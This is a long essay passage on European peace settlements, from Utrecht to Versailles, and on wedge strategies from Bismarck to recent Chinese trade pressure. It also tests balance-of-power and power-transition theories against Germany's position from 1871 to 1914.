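Louis XIV's death in 1715 soon tested these renunciations, because it left the throne to a sickly five-year-old. If the boy died, Philip would have the best claim under the traditional rules, and French lawyers doubted that a prince could sign such a claim away. But if the renunciation stood, the next king would be the Duke of Orléans, who was governing France as regent. Orléans therefore allied with Britain, and when Philip tried to recover Spain's lost islands in Italy, France joined Britain and Austria in a war against him. The child survived, so nobody had to enforce the bar on a union directly, but it was fairly secure in those years because Orléans stood to gain from it.

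The rest of the settlement was less stable. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, explains that eighteenth-century armies were too expensive to risk in decisive battles, so a losing state could hope to reverse the result in the next war. Dozens of small states served as prizes. Rulers also expected compensation whenever a rival gained land, and some acquired provinces they hardly wanted so that they could trade them later. As a result, no division of territory had lasting support.

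### Vienna

Napoleon had removed most of Germany's small states, and the victors did not restore them. More than 350 had existed before the wars, and the new German Confederation had 38 members.

The division of territory depended on what Russia wanted. Tsar Alexander's army already occupied the Duchy of Warsaw, and he refused to give most of it up. Prussia, which lost Polish land as a result, demanded all of Saxony. Austria and Britain objected and on 3 January 1815 signed a secret alliance with France, the country they had defeated nine months earlier. Alexander had what he wanted and did not want to fight for Prussia, which settled for less than half of Saxony and a large territory on the Rhine.

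Prussia's new land on the Rhine, the enlarged Netherlands, Baden, Bavaria, Switzerland and Sardinia formed a barrier around France. None of the smaller states could have stopped a French army alone. But according to Slantchev, medium-sized states could hold out longer than tiny ones, and France could not conquer one without visibly changing the map. Other powers would then have a strong reason to intervene. The barrier thus made it somewhat easier to recognise a bid for hegemony in time to stop it.

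France kept its monarchy, and its negotiators joined the inner council in January 1815. After Napoleon's return, the allies imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and an army of occupation, which left early, in 1818. The Duke of Wellington had argued that a France stripped of too much territory would fight to regain it. The allies were lenient partly out of generosity, but Britain and Austria also thought they might need France against Russia, so they helped stop Prussia from taking Alsace and Lorraine.

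### How long each settlement lasted

The next bid for hegemony came 19 years after Westphalia, 86 years after Utrecht, and 99 or 118 years after Vienna, depending on whether Imperial Germany counts. These intervals are a weak measure of how well the settlements worked. There are few cases, and the intervals include any quiet that had other causes, such as the enormous debts Louis XIV left behind. They also leave out wars that were not bids for hegemony, and Poland disappeared during the 86 years after Utrecht.

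The settlements rank differently when judged by whether the defeated state tried again. The Habsburgs made no further bid for hegemony after 1648, so Westphalia looks like a success. France made another bid after Utrecht but not after Vienna.

Slantchev cites a count of wars by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti. It lists 34 European conflicts between 1715 and 1814, and great powers fought each other in 20 of them. For the roughly forty years after 1815 it lists 13, and only the Crimean War of 1853–56 was between great powers. Wars broke out about once every three years in both periods, but the Vienna settlement stopped the great powers from fighting one another for four decades.

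### The Concert of Europe

After 1815 the great powers settled territorial disputes jointly, a practice historians call the Concert of Europe. Their alliance treaty of that year provided for periodic meetings, and they held several before Britain lost interest in 1822. After that they called conferences when a dispute required one. The Concert had no permanent organisation.

Its best-documented success was Belgium, which revolted against the Dutch king in 1830 and so broke the northern end of the barrier. Prussia was tempted to help the Dutch, and France to help the Belgians. France warned that it would resist a Prussian invasion, but it knew that annexing Belgium would mean war with all the other powers. King Louis-Philippe turned down the Belgian throne on his son's behalf. The five powers met in London and made Belgium independent and permanently neutral. French troops entered Belgium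 twice to drive out the Dutch and withdrew both times, though France tried to keep a small piece of territory until Britain objected.

In 1840 France supported the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four great powers signed an agreement against Egypt without France. France mobilised nearly half a million men. The four did not back down, and in October Louis-Philippe forced out his prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, who had been ready to risk war. The coalition of 1814 had re-formed within months, 25 years after Waterloo, over a territory that most of its members cared little about.

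### Three explanations for Vienna's durability

An even balance of power can't be the explanation. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, more than the 737,000 of Britain, Austria, France and Prussia combined. Slantchev warns that the Russian army was less ready for war than its size suggests, and Britain controlled the sea. But Russia was still the strongest land power in Europe, and no lasting coalition formed against it.

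In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), Schroeder argued that the rules of diplomacy changed after two decades of disaster, when statesmen stopped treating every gain by a rival as a loss they had to make up for elsewhere. Britain and Russia dominated Europe, but mildly, and the system rested on what Schroeder called "mutual consensus on norms and rules".

Slantchev replies that Schroeder infers the new norms from the peaceful behaviour they are supposed to explain, and does not show where they came from. Russia took Poland in 1815 against everyone's wishes, and governments returned to wars of conquest in the 1850s. On Slantchev's account, the powers wanted much the same things as before, but had different incentives because of how territory was now divided. Britain and Russia, which nobody could have stopped, were satisfied with what they had. France and Prussia were not, but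 almost any move they made would threaten some group of states strong enough to resist. The treaties therefore did not need to oblige anyone to defend the settlement. British diplomats acknowledged in 1818 that enforcement had been left to whichever injured states chose to act.

In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a state which has just won a great war can preserve its advantage for longer by limiting how it uses its power. It binds itself in institutions that also bind the others, and weaker states accept its lead because they have less reason to fear it. He sees Vienna as a partial example, with Britain in the leading role and the wartime alliance as the institution. He thinks such bargains hold better between democracies, and most of the governments at Vienna were autocratic.

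Castlereagh's conduct only partly fits this. Britain asked for no territory on the continent, but it did not want any. It did have large ambitions at sea and in the colonies, and he kept those subjects off the agenda.

The Greek revolt against the Ottomans in 1821 is a harder case for Slantchev. Russia had good reasons to intervene, and he concedes that no coalition would have formed to stop it, yet Alexander held back. Slantchev thinks Alexander valued the European settlement and did not want to upset it, but this is close to what Schroeder would say. Alexander's successor, Nicholas I, went to war with the Ottomans in 1828, so the restraint may have come partly from Alexander himself.

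Slantchev's account is stronger on how the system ended. The Vienna settlement had left out the Ottoman Empire, where Britain and Russia had conflicting interests. Napoleon III of France, who wanted to overturn the settlement, took advantage of this. The alliance of 1815 had barred his family from the French throne, but nobody tried to remove him. Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War, and Austria sided against Russia without fighting, even though Russia had rescued it from a Hungarian revolt in 1849.

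Two crises over Schleswig, a duchy claimed by both Danes and Germans, show the difference this made. In 1848 Prussia sent troops against Denmark but accepted an armistice under pressure from Russia, supported by Britain and France. In 1864 Prussia and Austria attacked together, Russia did nothing, and Denmark lost the duchy. Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Nobody at Vienna had foreseen that part of Prussia's strength by then would come from the coal and industry of the western lands it received in 1815 in place of the Saxon territory it wanted.

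### Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) is the usual example of a settlement that failed. Germany lost about an eighth of its European territory and a tenth of its people. The victors limited its army to 100,000 men, occupied the Rhineland and in 1921 set reparations at 132 billion gold marks. They also barred Germany from uniting with Austria without international consent, much as the powers at Utrecht had kept France and Spain apart. Hitler came to power in 1933, and Europe was at war again in 1939.

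Harsh terms alone don't explain the contrast with Vienna, since France also had to pay an indemnity and support an occupying army. But France had taken part in the negotiations and was soon back among the great powers. Germany had little say in the terms and did not join the new League of Nations until 1926. Slantchev criticizes the Versailles treaty for neither satisfying Germany nor deterring it.

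Deterrence was probably the larger failure. In 1815 France faced four great powers that had just beaten it twice and had agreed to fight it again if necessary. By 1919 Austria-Hungary had broken up, and Russia was in a civil war and absent from the conference. Britain and the United States promised to defend France against a German attack, but the US Senate never approved the American treaty, and the British promise depended on it. This fits Ikenberry's argument, since the strongest of the winners had declined to bind itself. Members of the League promised to protect one another's territory, a commitment almost as broad as the one in the Westphalian treaties. But France was now the only great power that shared a border with Germany. In the east, where Germany had bordered Russia in 1914, it now bordered new and much weaker states.

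## How a rising power keeps its opponents apart

Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 while France stayed neutral, and defeated France in 1870–71 while Austria stayed neutral. In 1866 France and Austria together had nearly four times Prussia's population. By 1871 Prussia had become the core of a German Empire with the strongest army in Europe, and no coalition had formed to stop it.

Otto von Bismarck, who ran Prussia's foreign policy from 1862, worked hard to keep its possible enemies apart, though luck and other governments' mistakes also helped a great deal. His policy was what political scientists call a wedge strategy, one meant to prevent, weaken or break up an opposing coalition. Napoleon's offers of separate peace were wedges too, though he usually had to win a campaign first.

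### Conciliating one opponent to press another

The fullest study of the subject is *The Power to Divide* (2021) by the American political scientist Timothy Crawford, which mainly covers diplomacy around the two world wars. Crawford's divider has a main adversary and a target, the state whose alignment it wants to change. It can threaten the target or reward it. Rewarding usually means conciliating one opponent to be harder on another, which Crawford called selective accommodation in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011). Defenders can use it to placate a lesser enemy and concentrate on the greater one, while expansionists can use it to persuade states that might have balanced against them to pass the buck, bandwagon or hide.

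At a 2022 seminar summarised in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022), Crawford set out what a government should consider before using concessions to divide its opponents. How much it should concede depends on how much harder the adversary would be to deal with if the target joined it. The divider also has to offer the target more of what it most wants than the adversary can, preferably something it can deliver soon and on its own. Scholars call this ability reward power. The divider's own allies may object to the concession, especially if they don't regard the same state as the main enemy. A modest request is more likely to succeed, because staying neutral is easier for a target than changing sides, especially if it is already inclined to wait, as Prussia was in 1805.

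*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg 2022) describes Egypt in the 1970s as a rare case of a state changing sides altogether. Egypt was a Soviet client that wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Soviet weapons had not won it back, and the United States had much more influence over Israel. Washington gave Egypt very little until after the 1973 war. It then arranged an Israeli withdrawal and provided generous aid, and Egypt moved into the American camp.

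Crawford thinks threats work less well than rewards because they can frighten the target into allying with the adversary. In September 1954 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, partly to show Washington how dangerous a formal alliance with Taiwan would be. The Americans had been hesitating over such a treaty, but after the shelling they signed it. Another political scientist, Yasuhiro Izumikawa, disputes Crawford's ranking, citing the American decision in 1953 to keep up an economic embargo on China. The embargo made China ask the Soviet Union for more than it could easily give, which Izumikawa thinks contributed to their later split.

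### Prussia's three wars

Bismarck's first useful favour was to Russia. When the Poles rebelled against Russian rule in 1863, Britain, France and Austria protested on their behalf, while Prussia offered to help suppress them. The offer required little sacrifice from Prussia, which had Polish subjects and did not want them to rebel too.

The next year Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Denmark had broken an earlier promise by tying Schleswig more closely to the kingdom, so the attackers could claim to be enforcing a treaty. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had warned in Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights would have more than Denmark to fight. But Britain had only a small army to send and needed a continental ally. The British had recently rejected Napoleon III's proposal for a European congress, and he saw no reason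 to help them.

Prussia and Austria soon quarrelled over the duchies, and Bismarck needed France to stay out of a war between them. He met Napoleon at Biarritz in October 1865. They signed nothing, but Bismarck let him think that Prussia would not object if France made some gain of its own, perhaps in Belgium or Luxembourg. Napoleon also had reason to wait because he expected a long war between two evenly matched states, after which both would need him as a mediator.

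Italy wanted Venetia, which Austria still ruled. In April 1866 it agreed to fight Austria if Prussia did so within three months, and Prussia promised it Venetia in return. In May Austria offered to give up Venetia if Italy stayed neutral, but the Italians kept to their agreement. In June Austria promised Venetia to France, to pass on to Italy, in exchange for French neutrality. Napoleon therefore expected something from both sides, and seemed likely to gain by staying neutral whichever of them won.

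The Italians lost their main battle at Custoza, but they kept a large Austrian army away from the decisive front in Bohemia. Prussia won there at Königgrätz on 3 July, less than three weeks after the war began. Some French ministers wanted to send troops to the Rhine at once, but Napoleon had not prepared for a short war and did not send them.

King Wilhelm of Prussia wanted to take Austrian land and march into Vienna. Bismarck, who feared that France would intervene if the war went on, talked him out of it. Austria lost Venetia to Italy, paid a small indemnity and gave up its role in Germany, but Prussia annexed none of its territory. Prussia took Hanover and several smaller German states that had fought on Austria's side.

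France now asked for its reward, which included land on the Rhine belonging to Bavaria and Hesse. Bismarck refused and used the demand to alarm the south German governments. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden had just fought against Prussia, but in August 1866 they secretly allied with it. When France turned to Belgium, Bismarck got the French ambassador to write out a draft treaty and kept it.

Tsar Alexander II disliked seeing Prussia depose fellow monarchs and proposed a congress on Germany's future. Bismarck sent a general to St Petersburg to calm him. The tsar learned that Prussia would not oppose him if he tried to end the ban on Russian warships in the Black Sea, which Britain and France had imposed after the Crimean War. In 1868 he promised to place 100,000 men on the Austrian frontier if Austria joined France in a war against Prussia.

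France declared that war in July 1870, after a dispute over a Prussian prince's candidacy for the Spanish throne. The declaration made France look like the aggressor and brought in the south German states on Prussia's side. Six days later *The Times* of London published the French draft on Belgium, which Bismarck had supplied. Britain, which cared much more about Belgium than about the Rhine, signed treaties with both sides to protect Belgian neutrality and otherwise stayed out. Many British politicians also thought a stronger Prussia would be a useful check on France and Russia.

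Austria's chief minister wanted revenge for 1866 and had been negotiating with France and Italy for two years, but the talks never produced an alliance. Italy wanted Rome, where French troops protected the pope, and Napoleon did not withdraw the troops in time because he feared offending French Catholics. Hungarian leaders, who had gained a large say in Austrian policy in 1867, did not want to fight for a position in Germany. Austria decided to wait for a French victory, but on 2 September 1870 the Prussians captured Napoleon and his army at Sedan.

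Most of Prussia's partners received what they had hoped for. Italy gained Venetia in 1866 and occupied Rome after the French left. Russia renounced the Black Sea rules in the autumn of 1870, and the other powers accepted this the next year. France instead lost Alsace and part of Lorraine.

### Did Bismarck divide his opponents, or find them divided?

Crawford's conditions fit most of this. Prussia needed only neutrality from every power except Italy. It also gave up little of its own, since Venetia was Austrian and the Black Sea rules mattered mainly to Britain and France. France could hardly make Russia a better offer, because it had fought the Crimean War to restrain Russia. Napoleon's case fits less well, because Bismarck gave him no reward, and the expectation of one was enough to keep him out for the few weeks that mattered.

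Prussia's opponents might have stayed apart anyway. Russia had not forgiven Austria for siding against it in the Crimean War, and Italy and Austria were enemies before Bismarck dealt with either. In 1865 few governments thought Prussia, the smallest of the great powers, was about to dominate Europe. Many were more worried about France under another Bonaparte. If nobody saw Prussia as a would-be hegemon, the lack of a coalition against it is weak evidence about whether states balance.

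This explains 1870 less well, because by then everyone had seen the Prussian army defeat Austria in seven weeks. Russia's promise gave Austria a strong reason to stay neutral, but Hungarian opposition and the first French defeats might have been enough without it. Bismarck's diplomacy probably had its clearest effect in 1866, when the treaty with Italy gave Austria a second front that it would not otherwise have had.

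### Trade dependence as a lever

Bismarck rewarded his targets once, with territory or a change in treaty terms. A large state can also reward a smaller one every year by buying its exports, and then threaten to stop. The economist Albert Hirschman, who had fled Nazi Germany, explained how this works in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Economists almost entirely ignored the book at the time, according to the economic historian Eichengreen in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*. Hirschman identified two ways that trade adds to a state's power. It can supply goods that make the state stronger (the supply effect), and it can make other countries dependent on the state's purchases (the influence effect).

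Suppose a small country exports goods worth 100 million a year, and half of that is tobacco sold to a large neighbour. If the neighbour imports goods worth 5 billion a year, the tobacco is 1 per cent of its imports.

If the trade stops, the small country might find other buyers for two-fifths of the tobacco, at 30 per cent below the old price. It would then earn 14 million instead of 50 million, losing 36 per cent of its total export income. The large country might have to pay 10 per cent more for tobacco from elsewhere, which would cost it 5 million, or 0.1 per cent of its import bill.

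The large country can also increase its influence by overpaying. If it buys the same tobacco at 20 per cent above the normal price, the small country earns 60 million, and stopping the trade would now cost it 46 million. The large country could buy the tobacco elsewhere for 55 million, so it would save money by carrying out its threat to stop buying. Meanwhile, the growers and merchants who benefit from the high price will press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer.

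Hirschman's main example was German trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany took about 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied about 52 per cent of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade in either direction. Germany also took around two-fifths of the exports of Hungary, Yugoslavia, Greece and Turkey, and roughly a quarter of Romania's. Five years earlier only Bulgaria had sent Germany more than a fifth of its exports. The 1938 figures for Germany include Austria, which it annexed that March, and this explains much of the rise for Hungary and Yugoslavia.

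The way Germany paid added to the dependence. Asenova (2007), in a thesis on German trade with Bulgaria, describes a clearing system in which payments went through blocked accounts and no foreign currency changed hands. Tobacco sales to Germany therefore built up a balance in Berlin that Bulgaria could spend only on German goods, not British or French ones.

Hirschman thought this pattern predated the Nazis. His index measured how far a country's trade leaned towards small partners, with higher scores showing a stronger lean. In 1925, under the democratic Weimar Republic, Germany scored 126 for imports and 158 for exports. Britain scored 111 and 114, and France 93 for both.

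Later evidence weakens the claim that Germany was already draining south-eastern Europe through trade before the war. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used secret German records of foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and after adjustment the regional pattern was similar to that of 1913. Massive exploitation generally began only when German troops arrived. This evidence does less damage to the influence effect, since a state that wants influence may well pay its partners generously.

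A better test is what the dependent countries did when they had to take sides. Hungary and Romania joined Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan in November 1940, and Bulgaria followed in March 1941. Yugoslavia also signed, but army officers overthrew the government two days later and Germany invaded. Greece fought on Britain's side, and Turkey stayed neutral until 1945. Romania, the least dependent of the six, joined Germany, while Turkey, which was much more dependent, did not. Romania had just lost territory to the Soviet Union and feared losing more. Hungary and Bulgaria had recovered land with German help. Trade made it harder to oppose Germany, but territory and fear of invasion seem to have mattered more.

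### South Korea and Australia

China has used the same kind of leverage against two American allies. In 2014 the American commander in South Korea proposed deploying the THAAD missile defence system to protect the country from North Korean missiles. China objected that the system would harm China's security. President Park Geun-hye, who had cultivated close relations with Beijing, avoided the question until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016, and agreed to the deployment that July.

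As Wallsh and colleagues describe, China then banned South Korean pop music and television dramas, discouraged tourism to South Korea and withdrew subsidies from electric cars with South Korean batteries. It was harshest towards Lotte, which had provided land for the deployment. By April 2017 about 90 per cent of Lotte's supermarkets in China had closed, often for supposed breaches of fire safety rules. But China kept buying South Korean memory chips, which its electronics factories needed.

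The system went into operation that spring. A new president, Moon Jae-in, delayed the remaining launchers but changed his mind within hours of a North Korean long-range missile test in July. In October his foreign minister told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD launchers and would not join an American regional missile defence network or a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day South Korea and China agreed to restore normal relations.

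Wallsh and colleagues call the outcome mixed, which seems fair. China did not stop the deployment, but it got limits on what might follow. It also lost goodwill, as the share of South Koreans who considered China a reliable partner fell from 33 per cent in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2019. In 2023 a later South Korean government agreed to much closer military cooperation with the United States and Japan. Even so, in *Legacy or Liability?* (2025), an assessment of seven American alliances, Chivvis found South Korea reluctant to use its economic or military power against China.

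The result is clearer in Australia's case. In April 2020 its foreign minister called for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China, Australia's largest trading partner, responded with tariffs of 80 per cent on Australian barley and 100 to 200 per cent on wine. It also stopped buying meat from several producers, and Chinese ministers refused to take calls from their Australian counterparts. That November the Chinese embassy published a list of 14 grievances.

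Australia did not withdraw its call. It increased defence spending, and in September 2021 it agreed with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership. China lifted the barley and wine tariffs in 2023 and 2024, after a new Australian government had adopted a milder tone but kept the submarine plan.

Hirschman's reasoning helps to explain why the pressure failed. China took roughly two-fifths of Australia's exports of goods, but the largest item was iron ore, which China's steelmakers could not replace quickly. China therefore restricted goods that it could easily buy elsewhere, and Australian producers could find other customers for many of these. Australia could also turn to an ally, far more than Bulgaria could in 1938. Its government had already been worried for several years about Chinese interference in its politics, so its response was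 only partly to the trade pressure. Chivvis considers Australia's will to work with the United States stronger than before but not steady.

Wallsh and colleagues examined six recent Chinese and Russian attempts to divide their opponents and counted one clear success, Russia's sale of weapons to Turkey. They conclude that rewards generally work better than threats. But in these cases China and Russia often turned to threats only after rewards had failed, so threats may have a poor record partly because governments save them for the hardest targets.

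One success can still matter a good deal. NATO, which includes Turkey, makes decisions unanimously, and Lee reports Crawford's warning that an adversary can gain a large advantage by winning over a single member, even a weak one.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other machines, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The trade is worth little. In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals. A state with no other source can therefore depend on a partner for something that hardly appears in its trade figures.

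China probably first used this lever in 2010, when shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat near islands both countries claim. Japan released the boat's captain, then spent years building stockpiles and investing in an Australian mining company, which made it less dependent on China.

In April 2025, after President Trump had sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, car makers in several countries had to stop some production lines. In October, China announced much wider controls, which would have reached foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. At the end of that month the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and postponed new export restrictions.

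China's controls gave it a way to hurt the United States, which had seldom faced such pressure from a trading partner. Eichengreen notes that Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation because the countries he studied were too weak to attempt it.

China's controls were badly designed for dividing its opponents. The April licences applied to every country, so they hurt America's allies as well as America and gave them all a reason to look for new supplies together. In October 2025 the United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan. China did offer European firms a faster route to licences in June, which was closer to the selective treatment Crawford recommends. Mines and refineries take years to build, so most of the affected countries kept negotiating with Beijing.

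The United States has also been using trade as leverage, often on its friends. Eichengreen compares Trump's use of tariffs to win investment and market access with Hirschman's influence effect, though Trump inherited his country's large market and did not shape it for this purpose. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. Both remained American allies, but they also rely on American troops for their defence, so it is hard to tell how much they would have conceded to tariffs alone.

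## Power, threat or overtaking as the trigger, tested on Germany from 1871 to 1914

For twenty years after unification, no coalition formed against Germany. By 1907 France, Russia and Britain had settled their main quarrels with one another, and in 1914 they went to war against Germany together. Theorists disagree about what makes states act against a strong rival. In Germany's case, the trigger could have been its strength, its behaviour, or its gains on Britain, then the leading power.

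### Waltz, Walt and Organski

In Waltz's theory, states arm or look for allies against a much stronger neighbour even if it has done nothing to alarm them.

Walt thought this left the Cold War unexplained, because Western Europe and Japan allied with the stronger of the two superpowers. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) he argued that states balance against the most threatening state. A state is more threatening if it has more people, industry and wealth, is closer, has forces better suited to attack, and seems to have more aggressive intentions. The Soviet Union was weaker overall than the United States, but its armies were in the middle of Germany and its government seemed more hostile.

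The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He saw the international system as a hierarchy in which the dominant state makes rules that favour itself and its friends. As other states industrialise, some grow faster than the dominant one. He thought a major war was most likely when a rising state that disliked the rules caught up with the dominant state. A rising state that was content with the rules could overtake it peacefully.

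Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) has a similar theme but puts more weight on costs. A leading state expands until further expansion is no longer worthwhile. The cost of defending its position then tends to grow faster than its income, while its rivals copy its methods. The leader can reduce its commitments, raise more money, or fight the challenger while it is still ahead. So in Gilpin's theory the declining leader might well start the war, whereas Organski expected the challenger to do it.

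Waltz and Walt try to explain whom states side with, while Organski and Gilpin mainly try to explain when the largest wars break out, so all four could be partly right. But balance-of-power writers have generally expected an even distribution of strength to keep the peace, and Organski expected the opposite. He wrote that a much stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, and that the weaker side "would be plainly foolish to attempt to battle for what it wants".

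### Equal sides and equal rivals

The two schools often mean different things by an even distribution of power. In a chapter of *Realism in Practice* (Orsi, Avgustin and Nurnus, 2018), Carsten Rauch explains that a balance exists when opposing alliances are about equally strong, while parity, in power transition theory, is between individual states. By the usual convention, a state with 100 units of power is at parity with any state that has between 80 and 120.

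The two can occur separately, as Rauch shows with four arrangements of great powers. The strengths below are invented to fit them.

| Strengths of the two sides | Balance? | Parity with the strongest? | Balance-of-power writers expect | Power transition writers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100 against 100 + 100 | Yes | Yes | Peace | Danger of war |
| 100 + 20 against 40 + 40 + 40 | Yes | No | Peace | Peace |
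| 100 + 100 against 100 + 100 + 100 | No | Yes | Danger of war | Danger of war |
| 100 + 50 against 30 + 30 + 30 | No | No | Danger of war | Peace |

The theories differ only in the first and last rows, and Europe in 1914 was closest to the first. Germany's economy was about as large as Britain's. The two alliances were roughly comparable, although Britain, France and Russia had about 28 per cent of world manufacturing, and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had about 22 per cent.

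The outbreak of war favours Organski. It counts less against Waltz, who claimed that balances tend to form, not that they always prevent war. Rauch also points out that power transition theory requires a dissatisfied challenger as well as parity, and realists mostly leave satisfaction out. Mearsheimer, for instance, assumes every great power short of dominance wants more power. Schweller is a partial exception, since his article on bandwagoning is subtitled "Bringing the Revisionist State Back In".

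### Bismarck's treaties, 1871–1890

After unification, Bismarck declared that Germany was "satiated", meaning that it wanted no more territory in Europe. France would not accept the loss of Alsace and part of Lorraine, so Bismarck tried to keep France without allies. In an 1877 memorandum, he described his ideal as a situation in which every power except France needed Germany, and their relations with one another kept them from combining against it.

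In 1875, after France had enlarged its army, a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight, and German officials hinted that Germany might attack first. Britain and Russia warned Germany not to. Bismarck let the matter drop and did not try it again.

Bismarck then built a set of treaties. Germany allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879 against a Russian attack. In 1881 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia promised to stay neutral if any of the three fought a fourth power, and in 1882 Italy allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary. When Russia and Austria-Hungary fell out over Bulgaria, Bismarck secretly signed the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887 with Russia alone. Each would stay neutral if the other went to war, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary.

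The arrangement was under strain before Bismarck left office. In 1887 he stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia began to borrow in Paris instead.

### From the lapsed treaty to the Triple Entente

Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890. The Russians wanted to renew the Reinsurance Treaty, but the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, thought it hard to reconcile with Germany's duties to Austria-Hungary and let it lapse that June. Germany then signed a colonial agreement with Britain and renewed its alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy early. To the Russian government, these agreements looked like a group that excluded Russia.

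France and Russia agreed in 1891 to consult each other in a crisis, and their generals drafted a military convention the next year. It committed each country to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other, or helped Italy attack France or Austria-Hungary attack Russia. Both governments had approved it by January 1894. Russia was an autocracy and France a republic, but they allied largely because each was afraid of facing Germany alone.

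Britain stayed out for another decade. In 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for 19 battleships, and in 1900 it raised the target to 38. Tirpitz expected the German fleet to remain smaller than Britain's, but he wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk fighting it.

Britain allied with Japan in 1902, and in the Entente Cordiale of 1904 it settled colonial disputes with France, chiefly over Egypt and Morocco. The next year Wilhelm landed at Tangier and declared support for Moroccan independence, hoping to show France that British friendship was worthless. Germany demanded a conference, but when it met in 1906, Austria-Hungary was the only great power to back Germany. British and French officers had meanwhile begun to discuss sending a British army to France.

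In 1907 Britain and Russia settled their disputes over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet in an agreement that did not mention Germany. In 1909 Germany pressed Russia into accepting Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and two years later it sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to demand compensation for French gains there. Both times Germany got at least part of what it wanted, but Russia rearmed, and Britain and France drew closer.

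Jack Snyder called this pattern the imperialist's dilemma. Tirpitz and Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, believed that armaments and brinkmanship could bring gains without war. Snyder, quoted in Peter Gellman's *The elusive explanation* (1989), argued that other governments could not distinguish these limited methods from preparations for "a decisive hegemony". Gellman thinks Snyder is too generous to Germany. He sees the lulls between crises as pauses in a conflict that the expanding state had chosen, and thinks that calling it a shared dilemma hides this.

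### Did conduct or growth come first?

The figures below show Germany's growth across four dates. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the two countries' output, and Paul Kennedy compiled the figures for ships and men.

| | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1913–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German output as a share of Britain's | 72% | 77% | 88% | 106% |
| German warship tonnage as a share of Britain's | 14% | 28% | 27% | 48% |
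| German soldiers and sailors | 426,000 | 504,000 | 524,000 | 891,000 |
| French and Russian soldiers and sailors | 1,334,000 | 1,219,000 | 1,877,000 | 2,262,000 |

Germany's output rose fairly steadily relative to Britain's, with no jump around 1890 that could explain why Russia changed sides soon after. German policy, however, had changed. The warnings of 1875 also followed a German threat, and the British staff talks followed the German challenge at Tangier. A simple version of Waltz's account does not easily explain this, because the main changes in alignment did not coincide with the main changes in German strength.

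Waltz could answer that France had little chance of an alliance with Russia while Russia still had a treaty with Germany, and that the balance he predicted did eventually form. He set no time limit, so a twenty-year delay does not refute him.

Germany's conduct explains Britain's agreements with France and Russia less well. In 1900 France had the world's second-largest fleet, Russia the third and Germany only the fifth, and both France and Russia threatened British colonies more directly than Germany did. In *The Pity of War* (1998), the historian Niall Ferguson argued that Britain came to terms with the two countries because they were dangerous to it, which would make the agreements of 1904 and 1907 closer to appeasement than to balancing. His argument is strongest for the original terms, which were almost entirely colonial, but weaker for how Britain used the agreements afterwards, since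 its staff talks with France were about fighting Germany.

Growth fits the war of 1914 better than it fits the alliances. German output came within 20 per cent of Britain's during the 1890s and passed it shortly before the war. But by 1914 German leaders worried less about Britain than about Russia, which planned to finish enlarging its army by 1917. According to a well-known story, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, saw no point in planting trees on his estate near Berlin because the Russians would be there in a few years. *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)*, an extract published by Schools History, quotes other Germans who expected their country to be "a world power or nothing".

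Wilhelm discussed a possible war with his military chiefs in December 1912, and one of the admirals present asked Bethmann to prepare the public for it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, drawing on the historians Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss, describe a wave of newspaper articles claiming that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first. Historians still dispute how far this evidence shows a plan for war.

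If fear of Russia was decisive, the danger came from Germany's expectation that Russia would overtake it. Gilpin's theory allows for such a war more easily than Organski's, though Germany was not the leader Gilpin had in mind. Germany could have been both a rising challenger to Britain and a declining rival of Russia, so the theory's prediction depends on which pair of states a scholar examines.

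### Can anyone identify a threat beforehand?

A common objection to Walt's theory is that scholars judge whether a state was threatening by whether others allied against it. They would call Germany threatening if other states allied against it and unthreatening if they did not, so no outcome could prove the theory wrong.

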